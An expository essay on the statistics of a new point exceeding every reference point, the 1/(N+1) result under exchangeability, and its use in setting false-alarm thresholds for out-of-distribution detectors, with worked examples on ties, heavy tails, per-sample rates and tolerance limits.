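# The probability that a new point lies beyond every training point, and its use in detecting out-of-distribution inputs

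## The question, and the terms it needs

A machine-learning system learns from a finite set of examples and then receives new inputs. Most resemble the examples, but some do not, and the system usually produces answers for those too, often with high confidence. Out-of-distribution detection is the branch of statistics and machine learning that tries to identify inputs unlike the training examples. One of its simplest tools uses a fact about rank order. If N reference points and one new point come from the same source, and their order carries no information, the new point is the most extreme of the N + 1 points with probability 1/(N + 1).

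Suppose a monitor scores every input to a network by how unusual it looks. It has recorded the scores of 999 ordinary inputs, and a new input scores higher than all of them. Before acting, an operator would want to know how often another ordinary input would score higher than all 999.

With N = 999, the formula gives a probability of exactly 1/1,000 that a new point scores above every reference point, provided no two inputs can tie. If ties can happen, the probability is lower. A new point scoring above every reference point is called an exceedance. The proof is short and uses only symmetry, so it requires no facts about the network or the distribution of the recorded numbers. It does require precise definitions of "ordinary" and "an order that carries no information".

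### Scores

Ranking inputs such as images, sentences or sensor records requires a score, which is a function that gives each input one number, with higher numbers meaning more unusual. For an engine that normally runs at 90 degrees, the distance from 90 is a score. A reading of 97 gets 7 and a reading of 80 gets 10, so 80 counts as more unusual. If the score were the temperature itself, 97 would count as more unusual. The 1 in 1,000 probability holds for both scores, but the choice of score determines which inputs rank highest.

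Distance from the average is one possible score. Another is surprisal, the negative logarithm of an observation's probability density under a model, which Hyndman and Frazier (2026) use in *Anomaly detection using surprisals*. Their data on the Old Faithful geyser form two clusters, short eruptions followed by short waits and long eruptions followed by long waits. An eruption between the clusters may be close to the overall average and still have a high surprisal, because few others fall there. Some authors instead give unusual inputs low scores, and negating those scores reverses the scale.

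### Strange inputs, false alarms and misses

An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the reference points. Lee, Park and Kang (2026) describe an example in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*. An object detector draws a box around each thing it finds in an image and assigns the box a class from a fixed list. Their detector had horses on its list but not giraffes, and it labelled a giraffe as a horse with confidence 0.96, so its confidence was useless as a warning. Lee and colleagues propose measuring how far the network's internal description of the box lies from those of the known classes, then ranking that distance among those of boxes known to be ordinary. On the resulting scale, where low values are unusual, the giraffe got 0.002 and a real horse got 0.92.

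A false alarm is an in-distribution input that the monitor flags. For example, a horse photographed from an odd angle might score above all 999 reference points. A miss is an out-of-distribution input that the monitor does not flag. If the giraffe had a value of 0.002, only one of the 999 reference points would have scored at least as high. A monitor that flags only exceedances would miss the giraffe, while one that flags the most unusual 5 per cent would catch it.

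The 1 in 1,000 is the probability that an ordinary input sets off the alarm. People easily mistake it for the probability that a flagged input is ordinary. If every input that reaches the monitor is ordinary, then every alarm is false, but the chance that an ordinary input sets off the alarm is still 1 in 1,000. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal P-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2023) discusses automated fraud screening, where someone has to review each suspicious transaction by hand and perhaps contact the customer. The reviewers' workload depends on both probabilities. The probability that a flagged transaction is ordinary also depends on how common fraud is, and the 999 ordinary transactions give no information about that.

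### Draws whose order carries no information

The most familiar way to make "the same source" precise is to say that the points are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes independently from the same distribution. Repeated throws of one die are i.i.d. because each face has the same probability on every throw and no throw influences another.

The 1 in 1,000 probability requires less than this, only that the points are exchangeable, which means that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024), a textbook on using ranked scores to attach error bounds to predictions, informally describes an exchangeable sequence as equally likely to appear in any order. In symbols, Z₁, …, Zₙ are exchangeable if, for every permutation σ of the positions, (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n)) has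 the same distribution as (Z₁, …, Zₙ).

Cards dealt from a shuffled pack of 52 without replacement are exchangeable but not i.i.d. The first card is an ace with probability 4/52, and so is the second for someone who has not seen the first. But the probability for the second drops to 3/51 once the first is known to be an ace, and rises to 4/51 once it is known to be something else, so the draws are not independent. They are exchangeable because reordering a run of cards doesn't change its probability. For example, an ace followed by a king has probability 4/52 × 4/51, and so does a king followed by an ace. Putting each card back and reshuffling would make the draws i.i.d., and every i.i.d. sequence is also exchangeable.

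*A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007), by Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk, describes the same idea by starting with the unordered values. One person observes a series of values, writes each on a tile, drops the tiles into a bag and shakes it. A second person looks into the bag and bets on the original order. If the bag holds 3, 4, 4, 7 and 7, and the series was exchangeable, the fair probability that the last value was a 4 is 2/5, since two of the five tiles carry a 4.

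Dealing cards makes later draws a little less like earlier ones. Draws can also be exchangeable when later ones tend to resemble earlier ones. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* gives an example equivalent to picking one of two coins at random and tossing it twice, where one coin lands heads nine times in ten and the other lands tails nine times in ten. Two heads then have probability 0.41, two tails 0.41, and each of the mixed orders 0.09. A first head raises the chance of a second from 0.50 to 0.82, so the tosses are far from independent, but heads-then-tails is still exactly as likely as tails-then-heads. Similarly, a camera's exposure setting may be slightly wrong in a way that affects all 1,000 pictures alike. The probability is still 1 in 1,000 as long as the new picture is affected in the same way.

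Exchangeability requires more than every point having the same distribution. Readings in quick succession, such as frames of a video, may each follow the same distribution but resemble their neighbours, so that their order carries information. If three normally distributed readings have a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours and 0.81 between the first and third, the last is the highest about 37 per cent of the time, compared with one third for exchangeable readings. Lee and colleagues, whose false-alarm bound assumes exchangeability, point out that detections within one image depend on each other in this way. The more familiar failure of exchangeability, a change in the source after the reference points were recorded, raises separate questions.

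### Why the answer should not depend on the distribution

A statement is distribution-free if it is true whatever distribution the data come from. For example, if we pick two people at random from a large town, the probability that the second is taller than the first is one half, ignoring ties. The same is true of income, even though incomes are very lopsided and heights are not. By contrast, the claim that one person in 1,000 lies more than 3.09 standard deviations above the average depends on the distribution. It is true of a normal (or Gaussian) distribution, the bell curve, roughly true of heights, and quite wrong for incomes.

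The distinction matters in practice for a monitor because nobody knows the distribution of its scores. As Bates and colleagues explain, if we knew how the scores of ordinary inputs were distributed, we could calculate how rare a given score is. But the distribution of the inputs is unknown, and they treat the machine-learning model that produces the scores as a black box, so we have no formula for deriving the distribution of the scores from that of the inputs.

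The traditional way around this is to assume the shape of the distribution. An engineer computes the mean and standard deviation of the 999 scores, fits a bell curve, and sets the alarm threshold at 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. The curve may fit most of the scores very well and still be wrong near the threshold. The mean and standard deviation depend mostly on the bulk of the scores, but only about one point in 1,000 falls beyond the threshold, so the engineer has roughly one observation to check the curve there. Hyndman and Frazier make the same complaint about estimated distributions in general, which they say are fragile in regions of low density, "precisely where we are looking for anomalies".

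The size of the error depends on the tail, the thin outer part of the distribution. Suppose the scores follow Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which looks much like a bell curve with thicker tails. Even if the engineer knows the exact mean and standard deviation, the alarm at 3.09 standard deviations will go off for about 6 ordinary inputs in 1,000 instead of 1. The true 1-in-1,000 point lies about 5.1 standard deviations out. Under a bell curve, only about one ordinary input in five million would score that high. Hyndman and Frazier simulated 1,000 observations from this t distribution and found that tail probabilities from a normal curve were far too small. When the data were normal and the assumed distribution was t, the probabilities were far too large. Estimates that counted how many observations had a surprisal at least as high stayed reasonably accurate in both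 cases.

After the market losses of 2007, people described the shocks at Goldman Sachs and other banks as 25-sigma events, meaning losses 25 standard deviations from the mean. *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (2011) calculates how rare such losses would be if they followed a bell curve. A loss of 2 standard deviations or more would have a probability of 2.275 per cent, and one of 25 would be expected once in about 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years. It is much more plausible that the bell curve was the wrong model.

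A neural network's features, the numbers it computes just before its output layer, follow bell curves closely in some networks but not in others, and it is hard to guess which. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) studied a popular alarm score that treats these features as draws from bell curves, and compared the features of several image classifiers with what the fitted curves predicted. The features of SwinV2 and DeiT3 had much heavier tails than predicted, while those of a vision transformer trained with a particular recipe came close to the prediction. A shortage of data cannot explain the mismatch, since each comparison used over a million training images.

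The same unevenness appears across a wider range of models. In *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026) measured how far the internal representations of examples in 36 vision, language and audio networks extend towards the centres of the various classes. They fitted a power law to the upper tail of these measurements, where a small exponent means a heavy tail and a very large one means a nearly Gaussian tail. The exponents ranged from 3.7 for one vision model to about 22 for a small language model. Heavy tails affect accuracy because a network misclassifies an example when the highest score among the wrong classes exceeds the score of the right class. A theory that assumed Gaussian tails overestimated accuracy by about 6 percentage points on average. A single correction per model, which closely tracked how heavy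 the tail was, reduced this error to about half a point.

Whether an internal signal follows a bell curve can vary between layers of the same network. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports measurements on ESM3, a protein model. If a signal follows a bell curve, the highest of 100,000 values should lie about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean. In layer 8, the highest value along one randomly chosen direction lay at 4.5. In layer 29, the median highest value over 5,000 random directions was 8.0. An engineer who checked the bell curve only on layer 8 would not have known that it fits poorly on layer 29 before moving the monitor there.

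None of these three studies measured the false-alarm rate of a monitor with a bell-curve threshold, and in some of the cases they report, such a threshold would have worked well enough. Where the curve fits, it can also distinguish a one-in-a-million score from a one-in-a-thousand score, which ranks cannot do. With 999 reference points, the rank comparison treats a new score barely above the highest of them the same as a score fifty times as high.

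## Why the probability is 1/(N+1)

*Breaking Records and Breaking Boards* (Glick, 1978) explains the result using weather records. The first year of rainfall figures is automatically the wettest so far. The second year is as likely to be wetter than the first as drier, so it sets a record with probability 1/2. The third is equally likely to be the driest, the middle or the wettest of the three, so it sets a record with probability 1/3, and the tenth year does so with probability 1/10. Likewise, if an operator has 999 reference scores, a new score from the same distribution exceeds them all with probability 1/1000.

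### The proof from symmetry

We number the points from 1 to N + 1, with the new point last, and let pᵢ be the probability that point i scores higher than all the others. If no two scores can tie, exactly one point has the highest score, so the N + 1 probabilities add up to 1.

Each of the N + 1 points is equally likely to have the highest score because the points are exchangeable. Swapping the last point with the first turns the event "the last score is the highest" into "the first score is the highest". The swap doesn't change the joint distribution, so the two events have the same probability. The same is true of a swap between the last point and any other. N + 1 equal probabilities that add up to 1 are each 1/(N + 1).

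Counting orderings gives the same answer. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (Kuchibhotla, 2020) proves that if n exchangeable scores cannot tie, each of their n! orderings has probability 1/n!. Three scores have six orderings, and the last score is the highest in two of them (low-middle-high and middle-low-high), so the probability is 2/6 = 1/3. With 1,000 scores, the last is the highest in 999! of the 1,000! orderings, so the probability is 1 in 1,000.

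As with the bag of tiles, the probability is the same even if someone sees the values first, as long as they don't know which point produced which. Suppose the top score is a million times the next one. If the new point is exchangeable with the others, the probability that it has the top score is still 1 in 1,000.

### Cases that break the premises

Suppose a faulty sensor gives every input a score of 0. The scores are exchangeable, but none is higher than all the others, so every pᵢ is 0 and the alarm never goes off. The probabilities are still equal, but they no longer add up to 1.

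Now suppose the sensor drifts upwards, so that the score of point i is i plus a random amount between 0 and 1/2. Each point has some probability of scoring highest, and these probabilities add up to 1 because no two scores tie. But they are not equal, because the last point always scores highest. An ordinary new input therefore sets off the alarm with probability 1. If the sensor drifted downwards at the same rate, that probability would be 0.

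The premises roughly hold for Glick's rainfall data. Glick took 65 years of Vancouver rainfall, separated them by calendar month, and counted record highs and record lows, reading each series both forwards and backwards. If the years are exchangeable, each count has an expected value of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/65 = 4.76. The 48 counts averaged 4.77. The match is partly luck, since the average of even 48 independent counts would typically miss by about a quarter of a record, and these 48 come from only 12 series. The same exercise with hours of sunshine gives an average of 4.67.

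Athletics results violate the assumption that every ordering of the data is equally likely. Glick reports that the statisticians F. G. Foster and A. Stuart found records to be much more common in the competitions of the British Amateur Athletic Association than in Oxford's annual rainfall. Training and recruitment had improved over the decades, so later results tended to be better.

Exchangeability is sufficient for the result but not necessary. Suppose three scores arrive in the order 1, 2, 3 or 2, 3, 1 or 3, 1, 2, each with probability 1/3. They are not exchangeable, because the order 3, 2, 1 never occurs, yet the last score is the highest one time in three. The proof requires only that the highest score is equally likely to be in each position. In practice, it is hard to justify that assumption without a reason to think that the order carries no information.

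### The proof by integration

If the scores are i.i.d. and come from a continuous distribution, a short integral gives the same answer and shows the step at which it stops depending on the distribution. Let F(x) be the cumulative distribution function, which is the probability that a score is at most x.

1. Suppose the new score equals x. Each reference score falls below x with probability F(x). Because the scores are independent, all N of them fall below x with probability F(x)ᴺ.
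2. The new score is itself random, so we average this probability over its possible values, weighting each by how likely it is. The result is ∫ F(x)ᴺ dF(x).
3. Substitute u = F(x). As x runs over all possible scores, u runs from 0 to 1, and the integral becomes ∫₀¹ uᴺ du = 1/(N + 1).

F disappears in the third step. The new variable u is the proportion of ordinary inputs that score below the new one, which is its percentile divided by 100. For any continuous distribution, a randomly chosen point is equally likely to have any percentile. For example, one person in ten is in the bottom tenth, whether people are ranked by height or by income. The chance of scoring above all N reference points depends only on the percentile, so the shape of the distribution has no effect.

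With N = 999, a new point at the 50th percentile of ordinary inputs exceeds all the reference points with probability less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰. The probability is about 4 in 100,000 at the 99th percentile, 37 per cent at the 99.9th and 90 per cent at the 99.99th. The average over all percentiles is 1 in 1,000, or 1/(N+1). About 37 per cent of the ordinary inputs that exceed all 999 reference points are below the 99.9th percentile, so a point can exceed them all without being among the most extreme thousandth of ordinary inputs.

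*Recurrence of Extreme Observations* (Wilks, 1958) does the averaging the other way round. If the highest reference score is y, the new score exceeds it with probability 1 − F(y). Averaging over the possible values of y, with u = F(y), gives ∫₀¹ N uᴺ⁻¹(1 − u) du, which is again 1/(N + 1). The true false-alarm rate for a given reference set is 1 − F(y), which varies from set to set, and 1/(N + 1) is only its average.

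The integral proof needs stronger assumptions than the symmetry proof. Multiplying the N probabilities in the first step requires independence, and using the same F for every point requires identical distributions. The symmetry proof instead assumes exchangeability, which implies identical distributions but not independence. Both proofs also need to exclude ties, which the integral proof does by assuming that F is continuous.

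The two proofs are more closely related than they look. *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (Vovk, 2025) discusses Bruno de Finetti's theorem that every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences. Generating such a sequence is equivalent to picking a distribution at random and then drawing every point independently from it. If the chosen distribution is always continuous, the integral gives 1/(N + 1) for each possible choice, so the overall probability is also 1/(N + 1).

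De Finetti's theorem does not extend to finite sequences. If a pack of 1,000 cards numbered from 1 to 1,000 is shuffled and dealt, the last card is number 1,000 with probability 1/1,000, as the symmetry proof shows. But no mixture of i.i.d. draws has the same distribution as the deal, because i.i.d. draws from 1,000 numbers would sometimes repeat a number and the deal never does. The integral proof therefore does not cover this case, even when combined with de Finetti's theorem.

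### Other ranks, and both ends of the range

The swapping argument also gives a probability of 1/(N + 1) that the new point has the second-highest score, the third-highest, and so on. A point has only one rank, so these probabilities add, and the new point is among the k highest with probability k/(N + 1). Wilks's integral gives the same result for i.i.d. scores. With N = 999, a new ordinary input is among the ten highest with probability 1 in 100 and among the fifty highest with probability 1 in 20. To flag the most unusual 5 per cent of ordinary inputs, an operator can flag every input that scores above the 50th-highest reference score.

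Glick uses this rule to break fewer boards in strength tests. To find the weakest of 1,000 boards, a laboratory can stop increasing the load on each board at the lowest breaking load so far. A board then breaks only if it is the weakest yet, and the expected number of broken boards is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5. To find the four weakest, the laboratory breaks the first four boards and loads each later board up to the fourth-lowest breaking load so far. The i-th board, for i greater than 4, then breaks with probability 4/i, and the expected total is about 26 broken boards, including the first four.

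The N reference scores cut the number line into N + 1 intervals, one for each possible rank of the new score, and the new score is equally likely to land in any of them, however unequal their widths. Durham University's *Nonparametric Predictive Inference* describes how the statistician Bruce Hill proposed in 1968 to use this property directly for prediction. The property doesn't determine where in an interval the new score will land, so it often gives a pair of bounds instead of a single probability. For example, an operator may want to know the probability that an ordinary input will exceed a limit that lies between the third- and fourth-highest of 999 reference scores. A score in any of the top three intervals exceeds the limit, and a score in the fourth may or may not, so the probability is between 3 and 4 in 1,000. Hill had to assume that the intervals are equally likely for a particular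 set of scores that the operator has already seen, because exchangeability alone does not guarantee it.

When both ends of the range matter, the new point lies outside the range of the reference points if it is either the highest or the lowest. It cannot be both, so the probability is 2/(N + 1). For the engine that normally runs at 90 degrees, a new temperature falls outside the range of 999 earlier ones with probability 1 in 500. If the score is instead the distance from 90, the probability of a new highest score is 1 in 1,000.

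Cook (2014), in *Distribution of a range*, derives 2/(N + 1) differently, using points drawn uniformly from an interval. On average, the range of N such points covers a fraction (N − 1)/(N + 1) of the interval, so the next point falls outside that range with probability 2/(N + 1). The substitution u = F(x) makes any continuous distribution uniform between 0 and 1, so the result holds for all of them.

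### Ties

Real scores often tie, for example when a monitor rounds its scores to two decimals or counts how many of five checks an input fails. The probability that the new point scores strictly higher than every training point is then at most 1/(N + 1). This is because at most one of the N + 1 points can score strictly higher than all the others, so their probabilities of doing so add up to at most 1. The points are still equally likely to do so, which means each probability is at most 1/(N + 1). Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the corresponding inequality for every rank.

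The probability can be far below the bound. Suppose a score is 1 for a proportion p of ordinary inputs and 0 for the rest, and that the inputs are independent. The new point scores higher than all 999 reference points only if it scores 1 and all of them score 0, which has probability p(1 − p)⁹⁹⁹. If the alarm also went off when the new score equalled the highest reference score, the probability would be p + (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. *Records in stochastic processes*, a 2012 review, calls the first kind of event a strong record and the second a weak record. The table shows how often each would occur per 1,000 ordinary inputs, along with the result of breaking ties at random.

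| Proportion p scoring 1 | Strictly higher than all 999 | At least as high as all 999 | Highest after random tie-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | almost 0 | 500 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.37 | 369 | 1 |

The second column never exceeds 0.37, whatever the value of p. The third is always above 1, so an alarm that counts ties as exceedances loses its guarantee. The general reason is that, with ties, the distribution of a point's rank "dominates" the uniform one (*A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification*, 2024), meaning that ranks tend to be higher than without ties. Both columns also depend on p, so with ties only the bound is distribution-free, not the exact probability.

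When an alarm flags more than the single highest score, how much ties lower the false-alarm probability depends on how many scores can share one value. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) proves that if at most d scores can be equal, ties change this probability by at most d/(N + 1). Suppose an operator flags inputs that score strictly above the 50th-highest of 999 reference scores, and at most ten scores can be equal. The false-alarm probability is then between 40 and 50 in 1,000. The bound is not useful for an alarm that flags only inputs scoring above every reference score, because its false-alarm probability is already at most 1 in 1,000.

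Ties at a score's maximum value are the most damaging. If one reference point reaches the maximum, no new input can score higher, so the alarm can never go off. The false-alarm bound then holds only because there are no alarms. When 0.5 per cent of ordinary inputs reach the maximum, a set of 999 independent reference points includes at least one of them with probability over 99 per cent.

Breaking ties at random restores the equality. Kuchibhotla adds a small independent random number to every score, including those of the reference points. The scores remain exchangeable and no longer tie, so the symmetry proof applies. Random numbers of any size would preserve the probability, but very small ones also preserve the order of unequal scores. In the two-valued example with p = 0.5, about 500 of the 1,000 points share the top score. The new point is one of them with probability 1/2, and it then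 receives the largest random number among them with probability about 1/500, so the overall probability is 1 in 1,000.

The drawback is that chance alone decides which tied inputs raise the extra alarms. With the faulty sensor that gives every input a score of 0, random tie-breaking would flag 1 input in 1,000, whether ordinary or strange. An operator may reasonably prefer "at most 1 in 1,000" to an exact figure obtained this way. A more informative score, if available, is better still. When rounded sunshine figures tied, Glick looked up more exact values in the daily weather summaries. The rainfall figures for May 1965 and May 1966 were both 2.89 inches, and Glick counted the tie as half a record, which is what a coin toss would give on average.

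### Scores that move together

Exchangeable scores, such as those from the camera with the wrong exposure setting, can be very strongly dependent. Kuchibhotla gives the example Wᵢ = Xᵢ + Z, where the Xᵢ are i.i.d. and Z is a random shift, independent of the Xᵢ, that all the scores share. If Z has 99 times the variance of each Xᵢ, any two scores have a correlation of 0.99. All 1,000 scores might lie near 50 on one day and near −80 on another.

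The probability of an exceedance is still 1/(N + 1), because the shift cancels in every comparison. The new score is higher than a reference score if X_new + Z > Xᵢ + Z, which is the same as X_new > Xᵢ. The result therefore holds for every value of Z, as long as the Xᵢ cannot tie. Kuchibhotla also shows that the scores remain exchangeable if Z affects them in a more complicated way, such as by stretching them, provided the same Z and the same rule apply to every point.

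A fixed threshold does not have this protection. Iyengar (2021) studied how many scores exceed a fixed threshold when each score is the sum of an individual part and a shared part (*On the Exceedances of Exchangeable Random Variables*). If 1,000 normally distributed scores are independent and the threshold is at their mean, the number above it is nearly always between 450 and 550. If the correlation between scores is 1/2, every number from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely. With a higher correlation, the most likely outcomes are that nearly all or almost none of the scores exceed the threshold.

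The result for a correlation of 1/2 also follows from the rank argument. At this correlation, the individual and shared parts have equal weight, so a score lies above the mean exactly when its individual part is greater than the negative of the shared part. The number of scores above the mean therefore determines the rank of that negative among 1,001 exchangeable numbers, and all 1,001 ranks are equally likely.

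In the same model, suppose the correlation is 1/2, the shared part changes from day to day, and a fixed alarm threshold lies 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. Averaged over many days, 1 ordinary input in 1,000 sets off the alarm. The probability is about 6 in a million on a day when the shared part is exactly average, and about 9 in 1,000 on a day when it is two standard deviations high. If the alarm instead goes off when an input scores higher than all of 999 reference scores recorded on the same day, the probability is 1 in 1,000 on both days. If the reference scores come from Monday and the new input comes from Tuesday, the 1,000 scores are no longer exchangeable, which is a case of distribution shift.

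### Scores with no mean

Heavy tails make averages unreliable, and in extreme cases the mean doesn't exist. *A new class of tests for convex-ordered families* (2025) describes the weight of a tail with a number α, which is smaller for heavier tails. Moments of order α or higher do not exist. The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, has α = 1, so it has no mean or standard deviation. The average of 1,000 independent Cauchy scores varies as much as a single score, so an engineer could not rely on a threshold set from the mean and standard deviation of such scores.

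The probability of an exceedance is still 1 in 1,000. The Cauchy distribution is continuous, so the substitution u = F(x) still works, and the symmetry proof doesn't require a mean. F doesn't affect the chance of an exceedance, but for a given N it determines how large one is likely to be. Falk, Khorrami Chokami and Padoan (2017), in *Some Results on Joint Record Events*, prove that, for i.i.d. scores from a continuous distribution, a new score that turns out to be the highest has the same distribution as the highest of all N + 1 scores. Integrating only up to x gives F(x)ᴺ⁺¹/(N + 1), the probability that the new score is the highest and is also at most x. Dividing by the probability of an exceedance, 1/(N + 1), leaves F(x)ᴺ⁺¹, which is the distribution function of the highest of N + 1 scores.

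For normally distributed scores and N = 999, half of the new scores that exceed every training score are more than 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and one in 100 is more than 4.3 above it. For the standard Cauchy distribution, half of all scores lie between −1 and 1, but half of the exceeding scores are above about 460, and one in 100 is above about 32,000.

The average margin over the previous highest score varies even more. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a new score that exceeds the previous highest does so by 1/1,001 on average. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the average margin is 1, and for the Cauchy distribution it is infinite. Over many repetitions of the Cauchy comparison, each with 999 fresh reference scores, the share of exceedances would converge to 1 in 1,000, but their average margin would not converge.

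## What the number means once the training data are fixed

Each repetition of the Cauchy comparison used 999 fresh reference scores, but a real monitor usually compares every later input with the same reference set. The false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 is an average over possible reference sets, so the rate for the actual set may be much higher or lower. If 100,000 ordinary inputs arrive each day, the average is 100 false alarms a day, but one reference set in 20 produces about 300 or more every day, and another one in 20 produces about 5 or fewer.

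A marginal guarantee holds on average over the random draw of both the reference points and the new point, while a conditional guarantee concerns the false-alarm rate for the particular reference set one has. Bates and colleagues imagine a company that buys an expensive set of clean data and builds a detector on it. A marginal guarantee means the method works on average across many companies with different data, which does not help a company that was unlucky in the data it got. In early work for the US National Bureau of Standards, Proschan similarly distinguished intervals that contain a given proportion of a population on average from intervals that contain at least that proportion in a stated share of samples.

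### The false-alarm rate of one reference set

Let R be the probability that an ordinary input scores above the highest score in a given reference set. If the scores are i.i.d. from a continuous distribution, we can derive the distribution of R in two steps.

1. For any proportion t, there is a cut-off that a proportion t of ordinary inputs exceed. R is greater than t exactly when the highest reference score lies below this cut-off, which means that all N reference scores do.
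2. Each reference score lies below the cut-off with probability 1 − t. The scores are independent, so all N of them lie below it with probability (1 − t)ᴺ.

R is therefore greater than t with probability (1 − t)ᴺ, so R has a Beta(1, N) distribution. Its mean is ∫₀¹ (1 − t)ᴺ dt = 1/(N + 1), which is the marginal probability.

With N = 999, most operators get a false-alarm rate below the nominal 1 in 1,000, but a minority get a much higher one. Half of all reference sets have a rate below about 0.0007, while about 37 per cent have a rate above 0.001, 5 per cent above about 0.003, and 1 per cent above about 0.0046.

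Recording more reference points lowers the rate R of an exceedance alarm but does not make it more predictable in relative terms, because the standard deviation of R is nearly equal to its mean for any large N. An operator can make the rate more predictable by recording more points and also lowering the threshold from the highest reference score to the k-th highest. The rate then follows a Beta(k, N + 1 − k) distribution, as Bates and colleagues explain. The three alarms in the table all have an average rate of 1 in 1,000.

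| Reference points | Alarm goes off above | Middle 90 per cent of rates, per 1,000 inputs | Share of reference sets with a rate above 2 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | the highest score | 0.05 to 3.0 | 14 per cent |
| 9,999 | the 10th-highest | 0.54 to 1.57 | 0.5 per cent |
| 99,999 | the 100th-highest | 0.84 to 1.17 | almost none |

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives the exact condition for such a guarantee, along with two simpler but weaker formulas. With the threshold set at the highest of 999 scores, the exact condition puts the rate below 0.003 at 95 per cent confidence. The simpler formulas give bounds of 0.009 and 0.040, so the exact calculation is worth doing for an alarm this strict. The exact calculation requires i.i.d. scores, whereas the marginal guarantee requires only exchangeable ones.

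### Tolerance limits and the rule of three

Wilks studied this distribution in 1941, after the quality-control engineer Walter Shewhart had asked how to make guarantees about mass-produced parts. Wilks's answer was the tolerance limit, a value calculated from a sample so that, with a stated confidence, at least a stated proportion of the population lies on one side of it. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) calls the 1941 paper the first important one on the subject. Wilks's key result is that the proportion of a continuous population between two ranked sample points has a distribution that depends on the ranks but not on the population.

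The highest of N sample points lies above at least a proportion γ of the population with confidence 1 − γᴺ. *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, a paper on nuclear reactor safety, uses this formula to find how many simulations of an accident are needed for the highest result to lie above at least 95 per cent of the population with 95 per cent confidence. The answer is 59, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048. With 58, the confidence is 94.9 per cent. Similarly, the highest of 999 reference scores lies above at least 99.7 per cent of ordinary inputs with 95 per cent confidence. An operator who wants 95 per cent confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 1 in 1,000 needs 2,995 reference points.

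The nuclear industry has found that such a limit can be loose. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested the 59-run method on a standard normal distribution, whose 95th percentile is 1.645. The method gave a limit of 2.313, about 41 per cent too high. In a simulation by Seung Wook Lee at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, the limit for a reactor's peak temperature varied from sample to sample by as much as the uncertainty it was supposed to measure. The limit is also too low in about 5 per cent of cases, as the 95 per cent confidence implies. Lee recommends using a lower-ranked result from more runs. The second-highest of 93 runs and the third-highest of 124 both meet the same 95 per cent standard.

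The limits can also be loose because ranks are whole numbers. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) calls this a major limitation of Wilks's method, because it often makes the limits more extreme than necessary. With 75 points, for example, the highest gives 97.9 per cent confidence of covering 95 per cent of the population, and the second-highest gives only 89.4 per cent, so someone who needs 95 per cent confidence has to use the highest.

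The rule of three, which medical statisticians use when an event has not occurred in a sample, also comes from the expression (1 − t)ᴺ. If none of 300 patients has a certain side effect, its rate is below 3/300, or 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The 3 comes from solving (1 − t)ᴺ = 0.05, which gives t ≈ 2.996/N. For 999 reference points, the rule gives the same 0.003 as before.

Unlike the doctors, who decide what counts as a side effect before the trial, the operator sets the alarm threshold after seeing the scores. This does not weaken the guarantee, as choosing a threshold from the data often does. The operator's bound fails only if none of the N scores falls among the most extreme proportion t of ordinary inputs, and that proportion is defined without reference to the sample.

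### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace's 18th-century rule of succession answers a similar question. If an event has occurred s times in N independent trials, the rule gives a probability of (s + 1)/(N + 2) that it will occur in the next. For an event that has never occurred, this is 1/(N + 2), or 1 in 1,001 after 999 trials.

The gap between 1/1,001 and 1/1,000 has no practical importance, but the two results rest on different assumptions. Laplace's rule is about an event fixed in advance, such as scoring above 50. It assumes that, before the trials, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely for the event's unknown probability. Another standard assumption, which puts more weight on values near 0 and 1, gives a probability of 1 in 2,000 after 999 trials without the event. The exceedance result needs no such assumption, because the reference scores set the threshold.

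The rank argument also explains the extra 1 in the denominator. Thomas Bayes represented trials as balls thrown onto a table, and Coolen, in *On nonparametric predictive inference and objective Bayesianism*, describes the unknown probability as an imaginary "ball 0". If ball 0 marks the threshold, an event occurs when a later ball lands beyond it. When none of the first N later balls does, ball 0 is the furthest of N + 1 balls. The next ball lands beyond ball 0 only if it is the furthest of all N + 2, which has probability 1/(N + 2).

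### Hill's assumption

Under Hill's assumption, written A(n), the next value is equally likely to fall in each of the n + 1 gaps around n values that the operator has already seen. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) writes this as a conditional probability:

Π(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ Iₖ | Y₁, …, Yₙ) = 1/(n + 1), for k = 0, …, n,

where Iₖ is the gap above the k-th lowest value and I₀ is the gap below them all. For the operator's 999 scores, the probability of an exceedance is then 1 in 1,000, with no averaging over other reference sets.

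Exchangeability does not imply that the probability is still 1/1,000 once the 999 reference values are known. The observer in the example of the tiles in a bag knew all the values, including the new one, but not their order, whereas the operator knows the reference values but not the new one. Someone who has watched 999 cards dealt from a pack numbered 1 to 1,000 knows the last card, so the probability that it is number 1,000 is 0 or 1, not 1/1,000. If an operator knows that ordinary scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the highest of 999 is 0.9998, the probability that a new ordinary score exceeds it is 2 in 10,000.

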